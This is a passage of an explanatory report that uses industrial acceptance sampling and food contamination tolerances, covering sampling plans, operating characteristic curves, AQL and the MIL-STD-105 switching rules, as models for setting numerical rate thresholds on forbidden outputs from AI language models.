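# Acceptance sampling and contamination tolerances as models for AI rate thresholds

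## Why a ban on AI outputs may need a number, and where product regulation found its numbers

A rate threshold puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system in breach when forbidden outputs exceed a stated share of a stated set of outputs. The alternative is a flat ban, under which a single forbidden output is a breach. Rule-makers face this choice because a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same question. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model may therefore refuse a request for help with a weapon ninety-nine times and provide the instructions on the hundredth.

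Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to one type of request once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes the request 100 times has a 99 percent chance of seeing no forbidden answers (0.9999 to the power of 100 is about 0.990), but a public service that receives a million such requests should expect about 100. The developer would almost certainly breach a flat ban, even if the tester found nothing wrong. The same developer would comply with a rate threshold of one in 1,000, which is ten times the model's actual rate. Some outputs may be harmful enough to justify a flat ban, but someone would still have to decide how many clean tests count as evidence of compliance.

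Manufacturers, their customers and food inspectors have long dealt with this kind of variation. A production line that makes good fuses also makes some defective ones, and grain reaches the mill with some insects in it. Acceptance sampling and legal tolerances for contamination developed to handle such goods. Both set numerical limits, whereas AI policy so far has mostly stated its limits in words.

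### What AI thresholds measure at present

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks from their models intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed early attempts to keep that promise. Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but the companies may choose whether to measure model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

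Raman and colleagues found that the common proposals base thresholds on compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is a number, the amount of computation used to train a model. Both the EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used such thresholds to pick out models for closer oversight. But training compute doesn't measure how often a model produces a given forbidden output, and that rate can differ greatly between two models trained with the same amount.

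Capability thresholds come closer to the harm, since an evaluator tests whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice towards a biological weapon, but they don't measure how often it does so. Risk thresholds, which combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity, look most like a rate. However, Raman and colleagues warn that for rare or novel catastrophes, the estimates rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when a regulator needs a specific cutoff.

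After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, judged existing threshold definitions "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". Their example is "meaningful uplift", which refers to the extra help a model gives someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The concern is real, but the phrase is not quantitative enough to enforce consistently. Two evaluators could disagree about whether identical test results showed meaningful uplift without either making a mistake.

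Some newer laws contain figures. Jackson and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Those figures fix the size of the harm, but a developer whose model produces a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts cannot tell from them whether that is too often. Jackson and colleagues also describe a method for turning thresholds into probabilities with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of cause and effect with a probability attached to each link. The method leaves the same gap, because such a network gives the chance that an AI-enabled threat crosses some level of risk, and a rule-maker would still have to work back from that chance to a permissible share of outputs.

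Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour and Krystal Jackson worked on both papers, and all three want more quantitative thresholds, so the papers are not independent evidence. The 2026 paper also covers only catastrophic misuse and parts of the problem of losing control of AI systems, so its conclusion does not apply to every content rule that a developer sets for its own products. For the thresholds that governments and companies negotiated after Seoul, though, the examples clearly show that the wording falls short of the promise that a breach could be assessed.

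### Two regimes for imperfect goods

In statistical lot inspection, a supplier submits goods in batches. An inspector examines a random sample from each batch, counts the defective items, and accepts or rejects the whole batch according to a limit set beforehand. The best-known rules of this kind are the US military standard MIL-STD-105 and its international relative, ISO 2859. The limit is based on a defect rate that the parties agree on. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the expectation as "perfect agreement" between producer and consumer on the quality level for each product characteristic. The published tables convert that level into a number of items to inspect and a number of failures to allow.

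Contamination limits work without any such agreement, because the state sets them for everyone who sells or eats the food. US law bans the sale of adulterated food and allows the government to seize it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes defect action levels, the amounts of harmless and unavoidable defects, such as insect fragments, at which it regards a food as adulterated. Regulators have set stricter limits for contaminants that make people ill, from a ban on any detectable amount to a cap on the share of a plant's samples that may test positive. An AI regulator's position would be closer to the FDA's than to a military purchaser's, because people harmed by a forbidden output have usually signed no agreement and cannot return the output as a purchaser can return a batch.

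### The vocabulary of lot inspection

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 torches, switches on 50 of them, and accepts the delivery if at most one fails to light. Each torch is a *unit*, the thing the inspector judges good or defective. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last edition of MIL-STD-105, defines the word broadly. A unit may be an article, a pair, a length, a volume or an operation, and it need not match the unit in which the factory ships or the customer buys. The document's sampling plans also apply to services, records and administrative procedures, as well as hardware.

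A *defect* is any failure of a unit to meet the specified requirements, and a *defective* is a unit with one or more defects. A torch with a dead bulb and a cracked lens has two defects but counts as one defective. Inspectors can count either, and the choice matters when a single unit can have several defects. The Department of Defense also graded defects by seriousness. Critical defects are likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from doing its job. Major defects are likely to cause failure or materially reduce usability, and minor defects have little effect on use. A purchaser could set a different quality level for each group.

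The 1,000 torches form the *lot*, the collection that the shop samples and then accepts or rejects as a whole. The inspector sets the boundaries of a lot, which may differ from what the factory calls a batch. The Department of Defense wanted each lot to consist, as far as practicable, of units of one type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. This matters because if half the torches came from a good week and half from a bad one, a single figure for the whole delivery would describe neither half.

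The *defect rate*, written p, is the true share of defective units in the lot. If 20 of the 1,000 torches are duds, p is 20/1,000, or 2 percent. The shop does not know p and could find it only by testing every torch. Instead, it switches on a *sample* of 50. These must be chosen at random, without regard to quality, so a clerk who picks the undamaged boxes has not drawn a sample in this sense.

The *sampling plan* consists of the sample size n, here 50, and the *acceptance number* c, here 1. The shop accepts the lot if the sample contains c or fewer defectives and rejects it otherwise, so it sends back all 1,000 torches if two of the 50 are dead. Inspectors write this plan as (50, 1). Under a zero-acceptance plan, where c is 0, the shop would reject the lot if one sampled torch were dead.

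A (50, 1) plan can accept lots that are more than 2 percent defective, even though one in 50 is 2 percent. If a lot is 2 percent defective and much larger than the sample, each of the 50 draws has approximately an independent 2 percent chance of being a dud. The chance of no duds is then 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.364, and the chance of exactly one is 50 × 0.02 × 0.98 to the power of 49, or about 0.372. The same delivery of torches, with 20 duds in it, therefore passes about 74 percent of the time and fails about 26 percent. Any plan short of full inspection can reject satisfactory lots and accept unsatisfactory ones. Statisticians call the probability of the first error the producer's risk and the probability of the second the consumer's risk.

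### From Bell Laboratories to ISO 2859-1

Acceptance sampling began in the telephone business. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, which needed very large quantities of small parts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) considered a producer who submits separate lots and looked for the cheapest inspection that would still protect the consumer. They used probability theory to put "a definite barrier in the path of material of defective quality". The American Society for Quality (ASQ) also credits Dodge and his Bell colleagues with the concepts of producer's and consumer's risk, and says the Dodge-Romig tables were published in 1940. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941), published in the Bell System's journal, presented four sets of tables and reported that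 they had contributed to important savings in inspection and production. This is the inventors' own assessment, though the tables were already in use.

During the Second World War, the military became a much larger user of the technique. Testing a shell by firing it uses it up, so an army cannot test all its ammunition. Vandenbemden (2024), in *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*, traces the military standards to this problem and dates the first Army Service Forces tables to 1942 and 1943. Bell staff were heavily involved in the early plans, according to a Bell Laboratories history, *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). The Navy produced its own tables at the end of the war, while the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University worked on the theory. According to NIST, MIL-STD-105A combined the Army, Navy and Columbia work in 1950.

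Versions B and C followed in 1958 and 1961, and version D in 1963. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted D in 1971 as Z1.4, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 1974, with minor changes, as ISO 2859. Brown and Rutemiller (1974) wrote in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* that the 105D plans by then dominated this type of sampling in the western world. Dodge and Romig had designed their plans to minimise cost, and a later statistician, Hald, had greatly extended the idea, but neither approach became widely popular. The military tables included no cost calculation. A user looked up a plan by lot size and acceptable quality level (AQL), the worst average defect rate still regarded as satisfactory over a continuing series of lots. The standard provided a way to apply that rate but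 left the consumer to specify it.

The Department of Defense issued the final version, MIL-STD-105E, on 10 May 1989 and cancelled it on 27 February 1995. In the cancellation notice, available on EverySpec as *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995), the department referred future purchasers to a non-government standard such as Z1.4. The change was small for those who already used the military tables, because the edition of Z1.4 then current, ASQ's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1993), was "completely compatible with MIL-STD-105".

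Vandenbemden points out that the 1999 revision of ISO 2859-1 changed some of the pairs of numbers that determine whether an inspector accepts or rejects a lot, although NIST treats the military, American and ISO standards as sharing the same basic tables. A contract that cites "the AQL tables" without naming a standard can therefore be ambiguous in borderline cases.

The current edition of ISO 2859-1 is the third, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), which replaced the 1999 text in January 2026. Its main addition is a procedure for skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors check only a random selection of lots from a supplier with a consistently good record. ISO also removed the printed curves that showed how likely each plan was to accept lots of a given quality, and added instructions for constructing them. The title of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection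 by attributes* (1989) used the term "acceptable quality level", while the current title uses "acceptance quality limit". What the military standard called a defective unit is now a "nonconforming item".

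## Producer's risk, consumer's risk and the curve that joins them

The curves that ISO dropped from its 2026 edition come from a short calculation that works for any sampling plan. Suppose the torch shop has grown and now buys lots of 10,000. It switches on 125 torches from each lot and accepts the lot if at most three are duds, so its plan is (125, 3). The calculation gives the probability that the shop accepts a lot at each possible defect rate. The shop and its supplier can read both their risks off a single curve of these probabilities.

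### The probability of accepting a lot

The lot is again much larger than the sample, so each torch drawn has about the same chance p of being a dud. One particular sequence of draws, with d duds and n − d working torches in a given order, has probability pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ. The duds could fall in n!/(d!(n − d)!) different sets of positions, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Multiplying the two gives the binomial formula, the probability of exactly d defectives in the sample:

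P(d) = [n!/(d!(n − d)!)] × pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

The shop accepts the lot if d is anywhere from 0 to c. The probability of acceptance, Pa, is therefore the sum of those terms:

Pa = P(0) + P(1) + … + P(c)

The binomial terms are tedious to work out by hand, and for low defect rates the Poisson formula gives nearly the same answers. It needs only the expected number of defectives in the sample, m = np:

P(d) ≈ e⁻ᵐmᵈ/d!

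The constant e is 2.718. Dodge and Romig considered the approximation good for defect rates below 10 percent, as long as a sample from a single lot is less than a tenth of the lot. The Department of Defense used the approximation to draw the curves for samples of more than 80 units.

If 1 percent of the torches in a lot are duds, m is 125 × 0.01, or 1.25. The Poisson formula gives probabilities of 0.287 for no duds, 0.358 for one, 0.224 for two and 0.093 for three. These add up to 0.962, so the shop accepts about 96 percent of such lots. The full binomial sum is 0.963.

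### The operating characteristic curve

Repeating the calculation at other defect rates gives the following figures for the (125, 3) plan.

| Defect rate of the lot | Expected defectives in the sample | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 1.25 | 96% |
| 2% | 2.5 | 76% |
| 3% | 3.75 | 48% |
| 4% | 5 | 27% |
| 5% | 6.25 | 13% |
| 5.3% | 6.7 | 10% |
| 8% | 10 | 1% |

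These points form the plan's operating characteristic curve when plotted on a graph. The curve starts at 100 percent acceptance for a flawless lot and slopes down smoothly, with no sharp drop at 1 percent to separate the lots that pass from the lots that fail. If the shop tells its supplier that it tolerates "1 percent defective" and then applies this plan, it will still accept about three-quarters of the lots that are 2 percent defective and almost half of those that are 3 percent defective.

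That one point doesn't determine the rest of the curve either. Suppose the shop tests only four torches and rejects the lot if any is a dud. This (4, 0) plan also accepts 96 percent of lots at a 1 percent defect rate (0.99 to the power of 4 is 0.961). At 5 percent, however, it accepts 81 percent of lots, against 13 percent under the (125, 3) plan. A supplier of satisfactory torches would do about equally well under either plan, but the shop's customers would receive many more bad lots under the smaller one. According to JMP's *Acceptance Single Sampling Plan* (2025), a manual page for statistical software, the AQL is "not a property of the sampling plan". People choose the AQL, then look for a plan that accepts lots at that level as often as they want. If a rate threshold for an AI system specified only "1 percent", it could likewise be checked with anything from a nearly useless test to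 a demanding one.

Larger samples make the curve steeper. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a (52, 3) plan, which accepts 98 percent of lots at a 2 percent defect rate and 50 percent at 7 percent. The shop's (125, 3) plan allows the same three defectives in a larger sample and accepts about 50 percent of lots near a 3 percent defect rate. But it also allows a smaller share of defectives, which accounts for some of the difference. Multiplying both numbers in the shop's plan by ten isolates the effect of sample size. The resulting (1,250, 30) plan allows the same share of defectives, but it accepts about 86 percent of lots at a 2 percent defect rate and only 12 percent at 3 percent, where the smaller plan accepts 76 and 48 percent. The curve would drop vertically only if the shop tested every torch and made no mistakes.

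The US agricultural regulation 7 CFR 42.140, which CustomsMobile reproduces, prints a curve for each sampling plan in its tables so that readers can see how well the plan distinguishes good lots from bad.

### Two risks at two defect rates

Neither risk has a value until somebody names the defect rate that goes with it. Kiermeier (2008), in *Visualizing and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans*, pairs the producer's risk, α, with a rate p₁ that counts as satisfactory, and the consumer's risk, β, with a rate p₂ that counts as unsatisfactory. The chances of a wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance are then:

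α = 1 − Pa(p₁)

β = Pa(p₂)

Suppose the shop and its supplier regard a dud rate of 1 percent (p₁) as satisfactory and 5.3 percent (p₂) as unsatisfactory. The (125, 3) plan then has a producer's risk of 3.8 percent and a consumer's risk of 10 percent. The chance of acceptance falls as the dud rate rises, so these are the highest chances of rejecting a lot at p₁ or better and of accepting a lot at p₂ or worse. Neither limit applies to lots between the two rates. A lot with 3 percent duds has close to an even chance of acceptance, and neither party can call the result an error, because they never agreed what the right decision would be.

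Dodge and Romig measured the producer's risk at a different rate, the average that the producer's process normally achieves. Under their definition, a supplier can reduce its risk by making better torches, without any change to the plan. Modern practice measures the risk at a rate the parties agree on, so their agreement determines α.

With a consumer's risk of 10 percent, the share of accepted lots that are bad can be higher or lower than a tenth, because it also depends on how often the producer submits bad lots. Dodge and Romig acknowledged in 1929 that consumers would prefer a guarantee that limits this share, but the consumer may have no reliable information about how often bad lots are submitted.

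Suppose one lot in ten has a defect rate of 5.3 percent and the rest have a rate of 1 percent. The (125, 3) plan accepts a tenth of the bad lots and 96 percent of the good ones, so about 1 percent of the accepted lots are bad. If nine lots in ten are bad, about 48 percent of the accepted lots are bad, and if all the lots are bad, every accepted lot is too. The consumer's risk is 10 percent in each case. Dodge and Romig chose this narrower guarantee because an unsatisfactory lot's chance of being accepted is no greater than the stated figure, however badly the producer performs.

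### Why the size of the lot matters so little

Testing a fixed share of each lot, which is many people's first instinct, makes a large lot much more likely to be rejected than an equally bad small one. Suppose 2 percent of the units in each lot are defective, and an inspector tests 10 percent of the lot and rejects it on finding a single defective. In a lot of 100, the inspector tests ten units and misses both defectives 81 percent of the time. In a lot of 1,000, the inspector tests 100 units and misses all 20 defectives about 12 percent of the time. In a lot of 10,000, the inspector tests 1,000 units, and the chance of missing all 200 defectives is less than one in a billion.

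The binomial formula contains n and p but not the lot size N, which is why the number tested matters so much more than the share. The formula is exact when the sample comes from a steady process that could go on making units indefinitely. For a sample from one finite lot, the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric formula, which allows for the fact that every unit removed changes what is left:

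P(d) = C(D, d) × C(N − D, n − d) / C(N, n)

D is the number of defectives in the lot, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* calls sampling from a finite lot Type A and sampling from a process or a series of lots Type B. The two formulas give almost the same answer unless the sample is a substantial part of the lot.

Dodge and Romig's tables show how small the correction usually is. For a supplier with almost no defectives, the tables give plans that accept a lot with a 1 percent defect rate no more than 10 percent of the time. Lots of 801 to 1,000 units require a sample of 205, and lots of 7,001 to 10,000 require 230, with no defectives allowed in either case. The largest lot in the second range is ten times the largest in the first, but the sample is only about 12 percent bigger. The binomial formula, which treats the lot as infinite,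 also gives 230.

Lot size still matters when deciding how much to test. A wrong decision on 10,000 torches affects more people than a wrong decision on 100, so a buyer may want smaller risks for the larger lot. But the arithmetic for a given pair of risks barely changes with lot size.

### Designing a plan from two points

The shop began with a plan and worked out the risks, but a buyer would normally start from the risks. Suppose the parties agree that 1 percent is satisfactory, with a producer's risk of at most 5 percent, and that 5 percent is unsatisfactory, with a consumer's risk of at most 10 percent. Kiermeier reports that standards often attach those two risks to the satisfactory and unsatisfactory rates. They are conventions, and nothing in the mathematics favours them. The plan must then satisfy both of these conditions:

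Pa(0.01) ≥ 0.95

Pa(0.05) ≤ 0.10

NIST writes the conditions as two equations in n and c, and notes that they have no simple, direct solution. Kiermeier's software starts with a sample of one and raises n until a plan meets both conditions. Since n and c must be whole numbers, the plan's risks will usually be slightly lower than the parties specified.

The shop can find the plan by hand with the Poisson formula. If it allows no duds, it must test 47 torches to bring the consumer's risk below the limit for lots with 5 percent duds, but it would then reject more than a third of satisfactory lots. With one dud allowed, the sample rises to 78 and the producer's risk falls to 18 percent. With two, the figures are 107 and 9 percent. With three, the shop must test 134 torches, and both risks are within their limits, at 4.7 percent for the producer and 9.9 percent for the consumer. The plan is therefore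 (134, 3), although the exact binomial formula would allow a sample of 132.

The original (125, 3) plan narrowly fails because it accepts 13 percent of lots at the 5 percent rate. Adding nine torches to the sample fixes this but raises the producer's risk from 3.8 to 4.7 percent. In a similar example on the JMP page, a larger sample with the same acceptance number raises the producer's risk and lowers the consumer's. Changing n alone moves risk from one party to the other. To reduce both risks, the parties must raise n and c together and pay for more testing.

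Dodge and Romig solved almost the same problem in 1929. For lots of 1,000 pieces from a process that averaged 1 percent defective, with a 10 percent risk of accepting a lot that was 5 percent defective, they arrived at a (130, 3) plan. They required the inspector to examine every remaining piece in a rejected lot. Rather than set a separate limit on the producer's risk, they chose the plan that needed the least inspection on average, 164 pieces per lot.

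A later example from Dodge and Romig shows how this method determines the producer's risk. It lists seven plans for lots of 1,000, all with a 10 percent chance of accepting a lot that was 3 percent defective. The producer's process averaged 0.45 percent defective. The (75, 0) plan had the smallest sample but required the most inspection, an average of 340 pieces per lot, because it rejected 29 percent of the producer's normal lots and those had to be inspected in full. The (325, 6) plan rejected almost none, but it always tested at least 325 pieces. The (170, 2) plan required the least inspection, an average of 205 pieces per lot, and its producer's risk was 4.2 percent.

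Plans also require larger samples when the parties want to separate rates that are close together. The next table shows the smallest plan, calculated with the Poisson formula, as the unsatisfactory rate falls while the satisfactory rate stays at 1 percent and the risks stay at 5 and 10 percent.

| Unsatisfactory rate | Units to test (n) | Defectives allowed (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 134 | 3 |
| 4% | 232 | 5 |
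| 3% | 393 | 7 |
| 2% | 1,238 | 18 |
| 1.5% | about 4,240 | 53 |

Halving the gap between the two rates, from 2 percentage points to 1 or from 1 to 0.5, more than triples the sample needed. Chance variation in the sample's defect rate shrinks only with the square root of n, so when the rates are very close together, halving the gap takes about four times as many tests. No finite sample from a continuing process could reliably distinguish a rate of exactly 1 percent from one very slightly higher. A single number dividing compliance from breach leaves a gap of zero, so a rule-maker who wants one must in practice accept a band of rates where the result depends largely on chance. The parties can place that band above or below the stated number, depending on who bears the burden of proof.

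The required sample size also depends on the absolute level of the rates. In the Poisson formula, n and p appear only as the product np, so dividing both rates by ten multiplies the sample size by ten. Separating 0.1 percent from 0.5 percent would take about 1,340 tests, and very low tolerated rates can make sampling infeasible.

In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, Hald (1978) called the two-point method popular but held that fixing α and β was acceptable only if they depended on the lot size and the other parameters of the problem. His objection is reasonable, because under fixed risks a buyer would test about 134 units whether the lot contained 10,000 or a million, although wrongly accepting the larger lot would let through 100 times as many defectives at the same defect rate. The two-point method makes the parties state their risks but doesn't help them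 decide how large those risks should be.

### AQL, limiting quality and average outgoing quality

Several percentages can describe the same sampling plan, and they are easy to confuse. The AQL is at the producer's end of the curve, where acceptance is likely. The Department of Defense warned that the AQL alone does not give the probability of accepting an individual lot. In its tables, the probability of acceptance at the AQL is generally higher for large samples than for small ones, so two suppliers held to the same AQL can face different producer's risks.

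A plan's limiting quality is the defect rate at which its curve falls to a chosen consumer's risk. Dodge and Romig called it the "lot tolerance per cent defective", which NIST shortens to LTPD, and some software calls it the rejectable quality level. The (125, 3) plan has a limiting quality of 5.3 percent for a 10 percent risk and 6.2 percent for a 5 percent risk. The Department of Defense tabulated limiting quality for both risks and recommended using it to choose a plan for an isolated lot. Its usual protection for consumers relied partly on tightening inspection after repeated rejections, which cannot help with a single delivery.

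The *average outgoing quality* (AOQ) describes the goods after inspection, averaged over many lots. It assumes that somebody screens every rejected lot, which means testing all the remaining units and replacing the defective ones. Rejected lots then leave the inspector with no defectives, while accepted lots keep those that the sample missed. If lots arrive with defect rate p, the average on leaving is:

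AOQ = Pa × p × (N − n)/N

The last factor accounts for the sample, from which the inspector has also removed any duds. For the shop's lots of 10,000, an incoming rate of 1 percent gives an average outgoing rate of 0.95 percent. An incoming rate of 3 percent gives 1.4 percent, and 5 percent gives only 0.6 percent, because the shop rejects most of the worst lots and removes their duds. The outgoing rate peaks at about 1.5 percent, when the incoming rate is about 2.4 percent. This peak is called the average outgoing quality limit, or AOQL. The long-run average outgoing rate will not exceed it, however bad the incoming torches are, provided that the screening misses no duds. Dodge and Romig made that assumption explicitly.

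The (125, 3) plan can therefore be labeled 1 percent by its AQL, 5.3 percent by its limiting quality, or 1.5 percent by its AOQL. Dodge and Romig thought limiting quality suited buyers who make occasional purchases and care about each lot. They recommended the AOQL for continuous deliveries whose lots are mixed in a common storeroom, since nobody will later know which lot a part came from.

Screening can raise the number of units inspected far above the sample size. NIST gives the average number per lot as n + (1 − Pa)(N − n). For the shop, this is about 500 torches per lot when the incoming rate is 1 percent and about 5,200 when it is 3 percent. Dodge and Romig regarded the expense as an advantage, because it pushed manufacturers to find and remove the cause of the defects. In their experience, the long-run outgoing rate would rarely exceed half the AOQL. They were describing their own system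 in factories that could inspect every piece, so the finding may not hold where the producer cannot fix the process or where testing uses up the product.

The AOQ formula does not apply without screening. If 3 percent of the torches in every lot are defective and the shop sends back the lots it rejects, it will return about half of its deliveries, and about 3 percent of the torches on its shelves will still be defective.

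## The acceptable quality level and the rules for a series of lots

If a supplier is consistently poor, repeating the same test on every delivery will not improve the torches the shop keeps. The Department of Defense therefore combined the sampling plans in MIL-STD-105E with rules for a series of lots. The test becomes stricter when a supplier fails it too often, and the inspector stops using it if the failures continue.

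### How an inspector finds the plan

Somebody must choose an AQL and an inspection level before the first lot arrives. The tables in *MIL-STD-105E* list 26 AQLs, from 0.010 to 1,000, each roughly 1.6 times the one before. Values up to 10 can mean either the percentage of defective units or the number of defects per hundred units. Higher values can only mean defects per hundred units, since one unit may have several defects. The inspection level determines the sample size for a given lot size. Inspectors normally use Level II, but they can choose Level I when less discrimination will do, or Level III when they need more.

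Suppose the shop now buys torches in lots of 3,000, with an AQL of 1 percent and Level II inspection. In the first table, the inspector finds the code letter K for lots of 1,201 to 3,200. In the main table for single samples, row K gives a sample of 125, and the column for an AQL of 1.0 gives an acceptance number of 3 and a rejection number of 4. This is the shop's familiar (125, 3) plan. The old lots of 10,000 would have come under letter L, with a sample of 200 and up to five duds allowed.

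The other general levels lead to different plans for the same lot of 3,000 and the same AQL.

| Inspection level | Code letter | Plan | Accepts lots at 1% defective | Accepts lots at 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | H | (50, 1) | 91% | 28% |
| II | K | (125, 3) | 96% | 13% |
| III | L | (200, 5) | 98% | 7% |

A contract that specifies an AQL of 1 percent but no inspection level therefore does not fix either party's risk. Four special levels, S-1 to S-4, are for cases where samples have to be small and the parties can tolerate large risks. The Department of Defense warned against combining these levels with a very low AQL. For example, the largest sample under level S-1 is eight, while the smallest sample for an AQL of 0.10 percent is 125.

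Some cells of the main table contain an arrow instead of a plan. A lot of 30 torches has the code letter D, which normally means a sample of eight, but D's cell for an AQL of 1 percent has an arrow pointing down to letter E. The inspector must use E's sample of 13, with no duds allowed.

Double sampling can reduce the number of tests. For letter K and an AQL of 1 percent, the inspector tests 80 torches first, accepts the lot if at most one is a dud, and rejects it if four or more are. With two or three duds, the inspector tests another 80 and accepts the lot if the total is no more than four. At a 1 percent defect rate, double sampling averages about 95 tests per lot instead of 125, but it is harder to administer. Multiple sampling works the same way with up to seven samples.

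### What the AQL promises

For a continuous series of lots, the Department of Defense defined the AQL as "the limit of a satisfactory process average". The process average is the average defect rate across the lots a supplier submits, excluding any resubmitted after a rejection. An AQL of 1 percent therefore applies to a supplier's production over many lots, and a single lot with 1.5 percent defective items may still come from a satisfactory process.

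The 1963 edition was clearer that the AQL protects the supplier. In it, the Department of Defense explained that a consumer who names an AQL is telling the supplier to expect the plan to accept "the great majority" of its lots, as long as its process average is no worse than the AQL. The consumer gets no guarantee that the plan will reject most lots that are worse than the AQL. The (125, 3) plan, for example, accepts about three-quarters of lots at twice the AQL.

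Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes the AQL as the worst quality that a plan will pass 95 percent of the time, and says that most people mistake it for an upper bound on the defect rate of the goods they accept. The 95 percent figure is only a convention, though, and the military tables do not keep to it. At an AQL of 1 percent, the chance of accepting a lot that is exactly 1 percent defective ranges from 88 percent under the (13, 0) plan to 99 percent under the (1,250, 21) plan, the largest in the normal table for that AQL.

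### Tightened inspection and the stopping rule

Inspection begins with the normal plan. If the inspector rejects two out of five or fewer consecutive lots, tightened inspection begins with the next lot. For letter K and an AQL of 1 percent, the tightened table keeps the sample at 125 but lowers the acceptance number from 3 to 2. The supplier returns to normal inspection after five consecutive acceptances. If the inspector rejects five lots under tightened inspection before then, the inspector must stop using the procedure until the supplier has corrected the cause. Inspection then resumes at the tightened stage. Only the first inspection of each lot counts, so a supplier can't improve its record by resubmitting a rejected lot.

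A supplier triggers tightened inspection within its first five lots if the normal plan rejects two or more of them. At a 1 percent defect rate, the plan rejects 3.83 percent of lots. The chance of no rejections in five lots is 0.9617⁵, or 0.8226, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.0383 × 0.9617⁴, or 0.1638. This leaves a chance of about 1.4 percent of two or more. At a 2 percent defect rate, the plan rejects 24 percent of lots, and the same calculation gives a 35 percent chance of triggering tightened inspection.

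Once tightened inspection begins, the supplier must pass five lots in a row before it fails five in total. At a 2 percent defect rate, the tightened plan accepts 54.4 percent of lots, so the chance of five straight acceptances is 0.544⁵, or about 4.8 percent. The supplier gets one attempt at five in a row at the start and another after each of its first four rejections. The probability that all five attempts fail is 0.952⁵, or about 78 percent. The table gives the results for several defect rates, assuming each rate stays constant.

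| Defect rate | Accepted under normal inspection (c = 3) | Accepted under tightened inspection (c = 2) | Chance of tightening within five lots | Chance of a stop once tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.6% | 97% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 96% | 87% | 1.4% | 3% |
| 2% | 76% | 54% | 35% | 78% |
| 3% | 48% | 28% | 83% | 99% |

Over a long series, the rules distinguish the two suppliers much better than either plan does alone. A supplier at 1 percent goes about 200 lots on average before tightened inspection begins, and one at 2 percent goes about ten. Leaving aside reduced inspection, the supplier at 2 percent triggers the stopping rule after about 25 lots on average, while the supplier at 1 percent triggers it after more than 6,000. The shop still accepts many poor lots before then, and the rules don't protect it when it makes a single purchase.

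Tightened inspection also gives suppliers that only just meet the AQL a reason to do comfortably better. At a 1 percent defect rate, the tightened plan raises the share of rejected lots from 4 to 13 percent, and the supplier has only about an even chance of having its next five lots all accepted. At 0.5 percent, a supplier would lose fewer than 3 percent of its lots even under the tightened plan.

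In 1963, the Department of Defense's rule was to stop inspection if a supplier stayed under tightened inspection for ten consecutive lots, unless the responsible authority chose another number. A supplier at the 1 percent AQL would have had about an 18 percent chance of being stopped for failing to get five lots in a row accepted within those ten. Under the 1989 rule, that chance is about 3 percent. For a supplier at 2 percent, it falls only from 84 to 78 percent. At least for this plan, the newer rule therefore stops far fewer satisfactory suppliers and nearly as many unsatisfactory ones.

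### Rewarding a good record

A supplier can also move to *reduced inspection* if the inspector has accepted its last ten lots under normal inspection, the total number of defectives in those ten samples does not exceed a limit in the tables, and production is steady. For letter K and an AQL of 1 percent, the sample size then falls from 125 to 50. The inspector accepts a lot if the sample contains at most one defective and rejects it if the sample contains four or more. If the sample contains two or three, the inspector accepts the lot but returns to normal inspection for the next.

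The reduced plan is weak on its own. It would accept about 98 percent of lots at a 2 percent defect rate, although about a quarter of all lots at that rate would pass with two or three defective items in the sample and bring back normal inspection. Because the consumer is relying on the supplier's record, reduced inspection starts only after ten good lots and ends after a single rejection or an interruption in production.

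A sampling scheme, as NIST uses the term, combines normal, tightened and reduced plans with rules for switching between them. The statistician John D. Cook, in *Military Standard 105*, compares such a scheme with an adaptive clinical trial, which researchers may change as results come in, but only by rules they set in advance. Because the switching rules are also fixed in advance, an inspector cannot relax the test for a favoured supplier or toughen it after an argument.

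Cook also points out that the switching rules throw away information, because the decision to tighten depends only on whether each lot passed, not on how many units failed. If the inspector finds three duds in each of five samples, the total is 15 in 625 torches, or 2.4 percent, but every lot passes and normal inspection continues. If two samples contain four duds each and the other three contain none, the overall rate is only 1.3 percent, but tightened inspection begins. A statistical model that pooled the counts would use the evidence better. Cook still defends the simple rules, because a procurement department can't review a custom statistical analysis for every purchase.

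### Critical, major and minor defects

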